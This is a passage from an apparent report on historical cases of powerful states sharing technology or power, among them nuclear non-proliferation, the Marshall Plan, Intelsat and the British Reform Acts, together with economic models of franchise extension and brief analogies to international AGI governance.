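The United States also had reasons not to strike that had little to do with restraint. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with too few crews and aircraft ready to deliver them. Its planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. The Soviet army, which still had 175 divisions, could probably have overrun much of Europe in response. American officials also saw no urgency. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, dismissed Soviet industry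 as an oxcart beside the American automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have become a realistic option if Washington had been more alarmed and had better intelligence.

The monopoly was therefore a strategic advantage but not a decisive one, since an attack would have brought heavy losses and might have failed. The four years show that a democracy can be the only country with a terrible weapon and not use it to rule the world, but they don't show what the United States would have done if it had been sure of an easy victory.

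Meanwhile the technology spread without anyone in Washington deciding to share it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed bomb secrets to Moscow. The American government's published account of the project also helped the Soviets, who printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves had supported its release because he believed it would be of little use to them.

### Reactors for many countries, weapons for one

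Peaceful uses were easier to share. The United States began sending radioactive isotopes abroad for medicine and research in 1947, while the McMahon Act still blocked most other exchanges. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the government to give other nations some restricted data, though not weapon designs.

The larger change came in December 1953, when President Eisenhower presented his Atoms for Peace proposal to the UN. He suggested that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other material to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity generation. A new law in 1954 let the United States supply reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it became mainly an inspector, not the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described. *you need to know about the baruch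 plan*, a recent post on superintelligent AI, notes that the agency was also far weaker than the authority proposed in 1946.

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so secrecy protected much less than before. Exporting reactors won the United States friends in countries the Soviet Union was also courting, and promised customers for American industry. The United States could attach conditions and stop supplying fuel to a country that broke them. The United States thus gained from sharing the technology, and its arsenal kept growing, from more than 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 a decade later.

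Separating the benefits from the weapons proved harder than the programme's supporters had hoped. The consultants of 1946 had relied on "denaturing", mixing nuclear fuel with other isotopes so that it could run a reactor but not a bomb. Denaturing never worked as a reliable safeguard. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

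The United States shared nuclear weapons technology with Britain after Britain had shown that it could build its own weapons. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but this did not persuade American leaders to resume the wartime partnership. They had more use for a capable ally after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and Eisenhower agreed that month to seek a change in the law. Britain carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test in November. In July 1958 the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that let them exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials.

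The amended law reserved the most sensitive design information for allies that had already made substantial progress on weapons of their own. Under the U.S. Code, a partner must also make "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". Britain met both conditions. Because Britain needed less help to build a bomb than any other ally, the United States gave up little by sharing, and it received British test data and nuclear material in return.

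Britain gained more control under some arrangements than others. Under Project E, the United States supplied bombs for British aircraft but kept custody of them, so it could withhold them. Under the Polaris agreement of 1963, Britain bought American missiles and fitted them with its own warheads. This gave it much more independence, although it still relied on the United States for the missiles.

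The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered everyone else a different bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

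Countries received reactors, fuel and training under this bargain, but the treaty set no quantities and gave them no way to compel a supplier. After India's test, the main exporters formed a group to coordinate their controls, and they became particularly wary of selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. These plants would give a country the most independence but also bring it closest to a bomb. More than half a century after the treaty, the five nuclear powers it recognises all still have their weapons.

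### Which states help others towards a bomb

The American record is only one case. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined why some states have given sensitive nuclear help to countries without nuclear weapons. He defined sensitive help as help with designing or building a bomb, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants to produce it. He excluded ordinary reactors. He also excluded American help to Britain in 1958, because Britain already had the bomb.

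Kroenig's data cover the years from 1951 to 2000. He paired each state capable of giving such help with each possible recipient, year by year, and used a regression suited to rare events to estimate what made a transfer more likely. Three of his estimates stand out:

- **Relative power.** The stronger a supplier was compared with the recipient, the less likely it was to help.
- **A common enemy.** Help was more likely when both countries had the same rival.
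- **Dependence on a superpower.** Suppliers that were less exposed to superpower pressure were more likely to help.

Economic motives, such as a supplier's need for export income, explained little. All these differences are between very small probabilities, because almost no pair of countries made a transfer in a typical year.

Kroenig argues that a bomb in a weak country's hands mostly constrains states strong enough to invade or threaten it. Those states lose freedom of action when the bomb spreads, whereas a weaker supplier loses less and may welcome its enemy's greater loss. France helped Israel when both were hostile to Nasser's Egypt, and China helped Pakistan against India. The Soviet Union's help to China in the late 1950s fits less well, because it strengthened a neighbour that soon became a rival. Moscow seems to have noticed the danger, and it ended the help within a few years.

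The main criticism is that the estimates depend on little more than a dozen supplier relationships, so reclassifying two or three could alter them. Pakistan is an especially difficult case. Kroenig treats the sales that the engineer A. Q. Khan's network made to Iran, Libya and North Korea as state assistance, but Pakistan's government denied authorising them. If Khan acted largely for himself, a theory about the interests of states does not explain those sales.

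Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) challenges the narrow definition of dangerous help. Using data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, Fuhrmann finds that countries receiving ordinary peaceful assistance were also more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought reactors for that reason. If Fuhrmann is even partly right, suppliers that thought they were sharing only the benefits of nuclear technology sometimes shared military power as well.

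## The Marshall Plan and Intelsat

While the United States was keeping the atomic bomb to itself, it began giving Western Europe billions of dollars a year through the Marshall Plan. In the 1960s it invited other countries to own part of Intelsat, a satellite system it could have built alone. In both cases American leaders expected their country to gain from sharing.

### Aid to sixteen countries

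In June 1947 George Marshall, the secretary of state, said at Harvard that the United States would help Europe recover if the Europeans drew up a joint programme. Sixteen countries did so. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) puts the aid they received between April 1948 and June 1952 at $13.3 billion, or $143 billion in 2017 dollars. More than 90 per cent came as grants. The economic historian Crafts, in a 2011 study also called *The Marshall Plan*, estimates that the aid cost a little over 1 per cent of American output a year. In the first year it took about 13 per cent of the federal budget.

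Britain received about a quarter of the Marshall Plan money and France about a fifth, followed by Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands. The average recipient got about 2 per cent of its GDP each year, but Austria got 5.7 per cent and Sweden only 0.4. The Banque de France gives a much larger figure, close to 10.5 per cent of GDP, because it adds up the aid over the whole period.

Most of the aid arrived as goods. Europe was short of dollars, so the programme paid American exporters for cotton, coal or machinery. The receiving government put the same value of its own currency into a "counterpart fund", which it could spend on projects such as railways and power stations if American officials approved. Each dollar of aid could therefore pay for an import and also help finance investment in the receiving country.

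Every country signed a treaty promising to stabilise its currency, raise production, lower trade barriers and supply information about its economy. Each country also had to treat West Germany as a normal trading partner. Congress added some conditions to benefit American business, such as requiring American ships to carry half the goods.

The United States withheld Marshall aid from Greece in April 1950 and threatened to do the same to Italy, but it did not always enforce its terms. As Crafts explains, American officials wanted moderate governments in France and Italy to survive, so they could hardly cut off aid to make those governments change their economic policies. Britain was too important an ally to push hard. It used 97 per cent of its counterpart fund to reduce its national debt and carried on nationalising industry.

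### The invitation to the Soviet Union

Marshall's invitation did not exclude any European country. According to the State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe*, senior officials had agreed a week before the speech that Eastern European countries could take part if they abandoned the "near-exclusive Soviet orientation of their economies". William Clayton, the department's senior economic official, argued that Western Europe could manage without Eastern Europe.

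The Soviet Union joined the first talks with Britain and France but soon withdrew. It objected that revealing national economic plans would infringe its sovereignty, and that the Americans only wanted to increase their exports. Its satellites also refused to take part, under Soviet pressure. Czechoslovakia had already accepted and had to reverse its decision.

The United States probably risked little by offering Marshall aid to the Soviet Union. Crafts presumes that Congress would not have supported the programme if the Soviet Union had joined, and he cites a game-theoretic argument that American officials expected a refusal. Like the Baruch Plan a year earlier, the programme required more openness than Stalin was likely to accept. The offer is therefore weak evidence that the United States was willing to share with its rival.

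### Markets, communism and relief

Clayton made the commercial argument at the same meeting. Europe was running a dollar deficit of $5 billion a year and would soon be unable to pay for American goods. He warned that if nothing changed, American exports would fall, surpluses would pile up and a depression would follow. He also wanted firm American control. In *Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton*, an interviewer reminds him of his memo to Marshall, in which he wrote that the United States "must run this show".

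Europeans spent about 70 per cent of the aid dollars in the United States. This helped American farmers and manufacturers, but it did not make the programme profitable for the country, because American taxpayers were paying for the goods. The United States would gain economically only if Europe recovered enough to pay for later imports itself, or if the aid prevented a slump. The programme also strengthened future competitors. By the end of 1949 it had authorised more than $167 million for European steel mills, most of which used a more advanced rolling process than had been common in Europe.

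Fear of communism did more to win over Congress. Communist parties were large in France and Italy, which the administration found to be its most persuasive argument. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the next month the Senate passed the aid bill by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74. Crafts thinks that Congress would never have approved another programme of this size without the Cold War. Steil (2018), in *Ten fascinating facts about the Marshall Plan*, recounts that a new American office also used the programme's administrative funds for covert anti-communist operations in Europe.

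Relief was also a motive. The United States had already given Europe about $11 billion between July 1945 and the end of 1947, and part of the early aid went through a UN agency to countries under Soviet influence, such as Poland. In December 1947 Congress provided a further $522 million to get France, Italy and Austria through the winter. But the changing mix of aid suggests that relief was not the Marshall Plan's main purpose. Food, feed, fertiliser and fuel fell from roughly half of the aid in early 1948 to 27 per cent in 1949, as raw materials and machinery took their place.

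These motives are hard to separate because they all favoured the same policy. Hungry people might vote communist, and a ruined Europe could buy little. The Cold War seems to have changed the form of the aid more than its size. The earlier aid was somewhat larger per year, but about two-thirds of it was loans and the rest was relief supplies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States switched to large grants for long-term recovery because of its new policy of containing communism.

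### What the aid did for growth

Western Europe recovered quickly. By the end of 1951 its industrial production was 55 per cent higher than in 1947, and total output had grown by about a third during the programme. The direct effect of the aid was much smaller. Crafts gives a simple calculation of its upper limit:

- Suppose a country invested all the aid, which raised investment by 2 per cent of GDP.
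- If its stock of machines, buildings and other capital was worth twice its annual output, the stock would grow 1 percentage point faster each year.
- Economists usually assume that 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.35 per cent, so growth would rise by at most 0.35 percentage points a year.

Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan used statistical evidence from the period and reached a similar result. They found that each dollar of aid raised investment by about 36 cents, but that investment was unusually productive. They estimated that the aid added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Over three years, that would leave output only about 1 per cent higher than without it.

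In 1993 Eichengreen and another economist, Bradford De Long, argued that the Marshall Plan worked mainly through its influence on policy. They called it history's most successful "structural adjustment program", the term for aid given in exchange for economic reform. After the war, workers, employers and taxpayers in countries like France and Italy disagreed about who should bear the cost of ending inflation. Aid worth 2 per cent of GDP reduced that cost and made compromise easier. The conditions attached to the aid pushed governments towards balanced budgets and freer trade. De Long and Eichengreen also thought the programme helped unions and employers agree on modest wage rises in return for high investment.

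The European Payments Union, which the United States helped to fund in 1950, is perhaps the clearest example of an indirect effect. European currencies were not freely convertible, so if Belgium sold more to France than it bought, it could not use the surplus francs to pay the Dutch. Each pair of countries therefore had to keep its trade roughly balanced. The union let each member offset its deficits with some countries against its surpluses with others, and provided credit for what remained. By 1958, trade within Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level, though other causes also contributed.

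Crafts accepts that the Marshall Plan's indirect effects were probably larger than its direct ones, but he doubts that anyone can measure them. Sweden's system of wage bargaining owed nothing to the plan. Spain, which was outside the programme, opened its economy in 1959 and also grew quickly afterwards. Without the programme, most countries other than Germany might have adopted similar policies a few years later. De Long and Eichengreen's theory is plausible, but the programme worked partly because Western Europe already had skilled workers, competent governments and long experience of market economies.

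### A satellite system with many owners

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. The United States launched the first communications satellite in 1958, seven years before the Soviet Union and sixteen years before any Western European country. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines why a country with such a lead would share ownership.

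Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit in April 1961. A satellite system that served poor countries as well as rich ones would also help win the poor countries' support. Grosselin, writing in *Space Force Journal*, finds that the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson administrations put cooperation with newly independent countries ahead of short-term profit. If the government had done nothing, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own system, mainly for the profitable traffic between the United States and Europe.

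In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build the satellite system together with other countries. Foreign governments had not demanded to be included. The Europeans considered setting up a rival but found they lacked the technology. Still, the United States needed their cooperation, because a telephone satellite is of little use without a ground station at the other end. It also needed other countries' votes to reserve radio frequencies, in a body where each country had one vote.

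Eleven countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. They contributed capital and paid for their use of the satellites, and their votes depended on expected use, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the votes. Forethought gives 60.1, but 61 fits the rest of the agreement. New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, taken proportionally from the founders, which would reduce the US share to just over half.

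This majority gave the United States a veto but did not let it decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

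The interim agreements also required the parties to renegotiate later, mainly as a concession to Europe. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted American control at first in return for a better deal later. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | About 61 per cent at first, and always more than half | No more than 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
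| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Other members' influence | Needed for important decisions | Weighted votes for most business, plus an assembly with one vote per country |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

The United States thus kept a promise to give up some of its control. It still had the largest share, and it would have struggled to run a global network against the wishes of the countries at the other end. In a history published for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT counted more than 100 Intelsat member countries.

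### What Washington kept

Intelsat members had free access to the inventions and technical data from its work. They could own ground stations and received returns on what they invested. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. At first this favoured American industry. Pelton (2025) lists Boeing, Hughes, TRW and other American aerospace companies among the firms whose factories and laboratories COMSAT and Intelsat could use. Hughes built the first Intelsat satellite, which went into service in 1965.

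The same year, the United States adopted a policy of using its technology to protect Intelsat from competitors. Under the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), revised in 1967, the government could refuse to supply satellites, rockets, detailed drawings, manufacturing methods or launches for any project that conflicted with a single global system. Officials did not have to accept an applicant's account of its plans. Ground stations and ordinary scientific publications were exempt. The American armed forces kept a separate satellite network, which selected allies could pay to use.

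When the United States offered to help Europe's rocket programme, the White House's *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (1966) tied the offer to these limits and to rules against spreading missile technology. When France and Germany later asked the United States to launch their Symphonie satellite, it agreed only on condition that they did not use the satellite commercially. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979.

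GPS is a simpler case of shared use without shared control. The US Defense Department built it for the armed forces. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, killing 269 people, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. From 1990 the military deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a practice it called "selective availability", so that positions could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Users found ways to correct the error, and the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections too. President Clinton ended the degradation in May 2000, after the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region. The change helped American receiver makers and made a rival system less attractive. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, partly because foreigners had no say in how the United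 States ran GPS.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought presents Intelsat as evidence that a leader can do better by developing an important technology with allies than by acting alone. It suggests a similar structure for an international project to build AGI, with weighted voting and a small group of founders. Its later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat.

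Forethought acknowledges that the comparison has limits. AGI would have far more military importance than telephone satellites did, so it would be harder to share. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. The most important difference may be how the lead changes over time. In 1964 the Americans agreed to renegotiate because they expected their advantage to shrink. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise to renegotiate, and its partners would have less reason to believe the promise. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce any agreement against a country with a decisive strategic advantage.

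### Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a general explanation of why a leading state might limit itself. He compares the settlements after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. Each war left one or a few states with far more power than the rest. A state in that position can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to build an order they will accept.

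Dominating weaker states is difficult because they resist or join together against the leader, whose advantage will not last forever. Weaker states, in turn, fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry argues that both sides can gain from a bargain in which the leader joins institutions that restrict how it uses its power, and the others accept an order that suits the leader. Over time, governments and companies adapt to these institutions, so leaving them becomes more disruptive, and the order can last after the leader has lost its advantage. Ikenberry thinks democracies make such bargains more easily because foreigners can watch their decisions being debated and lobby to change them.

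The Marshall Plan partly fits this theory. The United States let the recipients form an organisation that recommended how to divide the aid, and it encouraged them to trade with one another even when American exporters lost business. In early 1948 the State Department's *Report by the Policy Planning Staff* urged support for a Western European union as part of the programme's main purpose. A country that wanted only dependent allies would be unlikely to encourage them to unite. But no European government could vote on the money itself, and Congress had to approve it each year. The United States restrained itself more in NATO, the military alliance founded in 1949, where it promised to help defend its allies.

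Intelsat restricted American power more directly, because the United States needed other members' votes. Its timing fits Ikenberry's account less well. His leading state gives up some immediate advantage to secure lasting influence, but in Intelsat the United States took most of the control first and gave much of it up later. According to Forethought, American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. They did secure the design. Intelsat chose satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the Earth and can serve countries with simple ground stations. The choice was hard to reverse once members had invested in the equipment.

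### Aid as a weapon against a rival

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by competition for power and security, have a simpler account, in which the United States gave money to Western Europe to weaken the Soviet Union. A state concerned with relative gains can have reason to be generous in such a case, because aid that strengthens an ally also worsens a rival's position. From September 1950, after the Korean War began, the United States directed a growing share of its aid to European rearmament. It also used Intelsat to compete for influence in poor countries, although it had kept those countries out of the original negotiations because it expected them to demand equal votes.

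This account explains well why Congress paid so much and why the money went where it did, but it explains less about how the United States shared. Washington could have made separate deals with each European country and kept all of them dependent. The Soviet Union faced the same rivalry, yet it removed factories from eastern Germany and took reparations and goods at low prices from other countries in the region. The economist Paul Marer estimated the total at about $14 billion, roughly what the United States gave Western Europe. Soviet wartime losses partly explain this, but rivalry does not make every leading power generous to its allies.

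The end of the Cold War was another test, because aid given only to defeat an enemy should stop when the enemy disappears. NATO outlived the Soviet Union and admitted many of its former allies, as Ikenberry's theory would suggest. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after the United States had lost much of its political reason to support it. But by then fibre-optic cables and competing satellites had taken much of Intelsat's business, so it might well have been privatised even if the Cold War had continued.

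## The extension of the vote in Britain

Between 1832 and 1884 the British Parliament passed three Reform Acts, which raised the share of men who could vote from about an eighth to more than half. The Acts shared power, because new voters could help elect a government that taxed the people who had enfranchised them. The vote was also hard to take away, whereas the US Congress could stop Marshall aid whenever it chose. Economists still disagree about whether Britain's rulers extended the vote out of fear or because they expected to gain.

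### Who could vote

The rules for parliamentary elections had hardly changed in the two centuries before 1832. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, count 244 English constituencies, most of them boroughs, typically small market towns. Some boroughs had kept their seats since the Middle Ages even though few people still lived there. Outside London, Liverpool was the only large industrial city with its own members of Parliament. In many boroughs a landowner or the government effectively chose the member, and the smallest electorates had fewer than a dozen voters. Voting was public until 1872, so a landlord could see whether his tenants had obeyed him.

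| | Main change | Number of voters | Share of adult men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1832 | Rules differed from town to town | 344,000 to 450,000 | 12 per cent |
| Act of 1832 | Vote for borough householders with property worth £10 a year, and for larger tenants in the counties | 620,000 to 813,000 | 17 per cent |
| Act of 1867 | Much lower property requirement in towns | About 2.5 million | 33 per cent |
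| Act of 1884 | Similar rules for the counties, which brought in farm labourers | About 5 million | 55 per cent |

The voter counts are rough and do not all cover the same area, so the percentages are a better guide. The 1832 Act also moved seats from decayed boroughs to the counties and to cities such as Manchester and Birmingham, though 123 constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters. After 1867, workers were most of the voters in every urban constituency. All men, and most women over 30, gained the vote in 1918, and women gained it on the same terms as men in 1928.

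### Why a promise was not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why a rich elite would give the vote to people who would use it to tax the rich. They answer that the elite feared a revolution and could not prevent one with promises. In their model, a country has a rich minority that governs and a poor majority that does not. Each year goes as follows:

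1. Everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt. In most years they are too disorganised.
2. The elite either extends the vote for good, or keeps power and decides how much of its income to hand over.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and the rich lose everything, but it destroys part of the economy.
4. If the poor have the vote, they set the highest tax that is worth collecting. Above that rate, the rich would move their property into uses that the state cannot tax.

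Suppose there are eight poor people who earn 10 a year each and two rich people who earn 60. The highest workable tax is 40 per cent, and the state divides the revenue equally among all ten. This raises each poor person's income to 14 and lowers each rich person's to 44. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the poor to share the rest, which comes to 12.5 each. Everyone values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's.

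The poor would rather have 14 every year than revolt for 12.5. If they believed that the elite would keep paying, nobody would need a revolution or a reform. But the elite has a reason to pay only while it is in danger. If the poor can threaten a revolt in one year out of ten, they expect 14 this year and 10 in most later years, which is worth about as much to them as a steady 10.8. That is less than 12.5, so they revolt while they can unless they get the vote, which lets them collect the tax in quiet years too. Reform costs each rich person 16 a year, but a revolution would cost 60.

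The elite here has the same commitment problem as the flatmate who will no longer need the deal after graduating. It solves this by giving the other side the power to enforce the promise.

The model also implies that the poor are less likely to get the vote if they can threaten the elite often. In the example, if they could revolt in more than about 58 per cent of years, they could rely on transfers and would not need the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state decades before it became a full democracy in 1919. The outcome is less clear when threats are neither rare nor frequent, because the poor may accept a temporary payment if they expect to win the vote in the next crisis. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the proposition that contains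 the threshold.

The model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. This held in Britain, where each extension of the vote lasted, but not in France. France gave all men the vote after its revolution of 1848, but new restrictions in 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

### Reform or repression

The elite in the 2000 model cannot use force to stay in power. Robinson and Acemoglu (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, add this option. They conclude that elites create democracy when the poor do not believe promises of concessions and repression would cost the elite more, over the years, than the taxes it would pay in a democracy.

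In the example, those taxes cost each rich person 16 a year. If the poor can revolt in one year out of ten, the elite needs to repress them only this year and about once a decade afterwards. A crackdown that always worked would then be cheaper than reform unless it cost each rich person more than 84, which is well over a year's income. Rare threats therefore make repression cheap as well as making the elite's promises worthless.

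The risk that a crackdown fails matters more. If a crackdown cost nothing but failure meant losing everything, reform would be the elite's better choice once each crackdown had more than about a 16 per cent chance of failing. An elite therefore has a strong reason to share power when it doubts its soldiers' loyalty, but little reason when it trusts them.

British governments combined reform with force. The Whig party, which introduced the first Reform Bill, also sent troops against rioting farm labourers in the winter of 1830–31.

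### A test from the Swing riots

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory partly by quoting Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, who told Parliament he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. Politicians also have reason to exaggerate a danger when they want votes for a bill, so evidence of how people behaved is more useful than speeches.

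Aidt and Franck found such evidence in the riots that the Whigs put down. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to burn haystacks and smash threshing machines, and the unrest spread across southern and eastern England. Farmers and landowners received threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". The riots peaked in November and ended in the spring. Britain happened to hold general elections just before and just after the riots. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on the Reform Bill, which the Whigs and a few Radicals supported and nearly all Tories opposed.

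Aidt and Franck used a catalogue of 2,818 riots to count those within 10 kilometres of each constituency. They then tested whether places with more riots elected more reformers in 1831, after allowing for earlier election results, the local economy and the influence of patrons. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of seats. That share averaged 42.9 per cent in 1830 and 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the increase to the riots, but their calculation that the riots alone would have raised the share to 48.1 per cent implies nearer two-fifths.

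Other methods gave larger effects. Aidt and Franck found a difference of about 14 points between constituencies that had more than one riot nearby and similar ones that had one or none. They also estimated the effect using walking time from the village of Sevenoaks. The riots spread from there along the main roads, so walking time should predict how many riots a place had, for reasons unrelated to its politics. This method gave 2.5 points for each riot, enough to explain the whole swing to the reformers. That estimate is less secure, because distance from Sevenoaks is hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes the south-east of England.

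Two checks make the general result more convincing. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect. Voters seem to have reacted to violence that they or their neighbours had seen.

The riots' effect on Parliament itself is less clear. The Commons had first approved the bill on 22 March 1831, before the election, by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019) study that vote in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* and find that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important, and that some members backed the bill because it suited them politically. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest did not. The House of Lords then rejected the bill in the autumn, and gave way in 1832 only after more urban unrest and the king's promise to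 appoint new lords if necessary.

The 1832 Act also gave the rioters nothing. The new voters were mainly middle-class, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a partial reform makes the elite's promise believable only if it gives the poor a majority. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. If so, the elite was recruiting allies against a revolution more than making a deal with the people who might start one. The 1867 Act fits the model better, since it followed large riots in London's Hyde Park and gave the vote to many urban workers.

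### What the elite stood to gain

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show that most existing voters could gain from extending the vote even if nobody threatened them. When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving favours to just enough of them. As the number of voters grows, buying a majority becomes too expensive, and politicians do better by promising things that benefit everyone.

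Suppose a town has 100 people with £1 each, and only 50 of them can vote. Sewers would cost the whole £100 but would be worth £3 to every resident. One party promises sewers, and the other promises to tax everybody and give slightly more than £3 to each of 33 voters. The second party wins by 33 votes to 17, and the town gets no sewers. If all 100 residents could vote, the same bribe would win only 33 votes out of 100, so both parties would promise sewers. The 33 favoured voters would be about as well off as before, and the other 17 would gain £3 each. Voters who did not know which group they would be in would therefore support extending the vote.

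In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, some of the elite lose, but most can still gain if public goods are valuable enough. They argue that public goods had become that valuable in British cities. Cholera killed about 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in large provincial cities in the 1830s was only 29 years. The rich could not entirely avoid the diseases of the slums. Small groups often controlled town governments, let public land cheaply to their own members and spent public money on feasts. In 1835, three years after the first Reform Act, a new law let local taxpayers elect most members of their town councils.

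The record of public spending fits this account better than a simple story of redistribution. Local government's share of all government spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on the poor fell from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. In 1834, two years after the first Reform Act, a new law gave wealthy property owners up to six votes each in elections for the boards that ran poor relief. An elite that wanted to buy off the poor is unlikely to have passed such a law.

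Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise the changes that came later. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900, and income inequality fell over the same years. The government introduced old-age pensions and health and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914. This is the kind of redistribution their theory predicts, but much of it came about 40 years after the 1867 Act, by which time many other things had changed.

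The two theories are compatible, as Lizzeri and Persico accept. The desire for better government seems to explain much of the 1832 Act, and popular pressure more of the 1867 Act. Under both theories, the elite extended the vote out of self-interest rather than generosity. It would have had less to gain from reform if it could have protected its own health without cleaning up the slums, and less reason to make a lasting promise if it had had nothing to fear from a revolt.

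### How often rulers share power on purpose

Britain is one of the best-studied cases, but it may not be typical. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, find that credible threats of revolution also led to reform in other European countries and in Africa. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, looked at every transition to democracy since 1800. Deliberate reasons for sharing power, such as preventing a revolution, persuading citizens to fight in a war, or getting governments to provide public goods, might explain up to about a third of the cases. In more than two-thirds, the evidence suggests that rulers were trying to keep their power and lost it through their own mistakes.

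In an earlier version of the study, Treisman (2017) lists the common errors. Some rulers called elections or started wars and then lost them, while others ignored unrest until it overthrew them. Limited reforms went further than rulers intended, and some regimes chose a leader who secretly favored democracy. Argentina's generals, for instance, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war, and had to hold free elections the next year. Treisman attributes such errors partly to overconfidence and to people's habit of overestimating how much they control.

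Not every fallen ruler made an obvious mistake. *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman's essay for general readers in Asterisk, gives the example of Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, a president of Ecuador. Mass protests forced him out during the Great Depression, and it is hard to think of anything that would have kept him in office.

The exact proportions depend on judgements about what rulers wanted and expected. A dictator who calls an election he has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and then loses, may have taken a sensible risk. But even if Treisman misjudged a fair number of cases, deliberate sharing would still be far from the usual way rulers give up power. His findings also leave some hope for people without power, since rulers who want to keep all their power often fail.

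The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong study ruling parties that choose to share power while they are still strong. They argue in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that a ruling party must hold fair elections to make a country democratic, but does not have to lose them. A party with a good economic record and many loyal supporters may expect to keep governing. In *The American Prospect* (2012), they describe Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia as countries where ruling parties conceded democracy while confident that they would stay in power.

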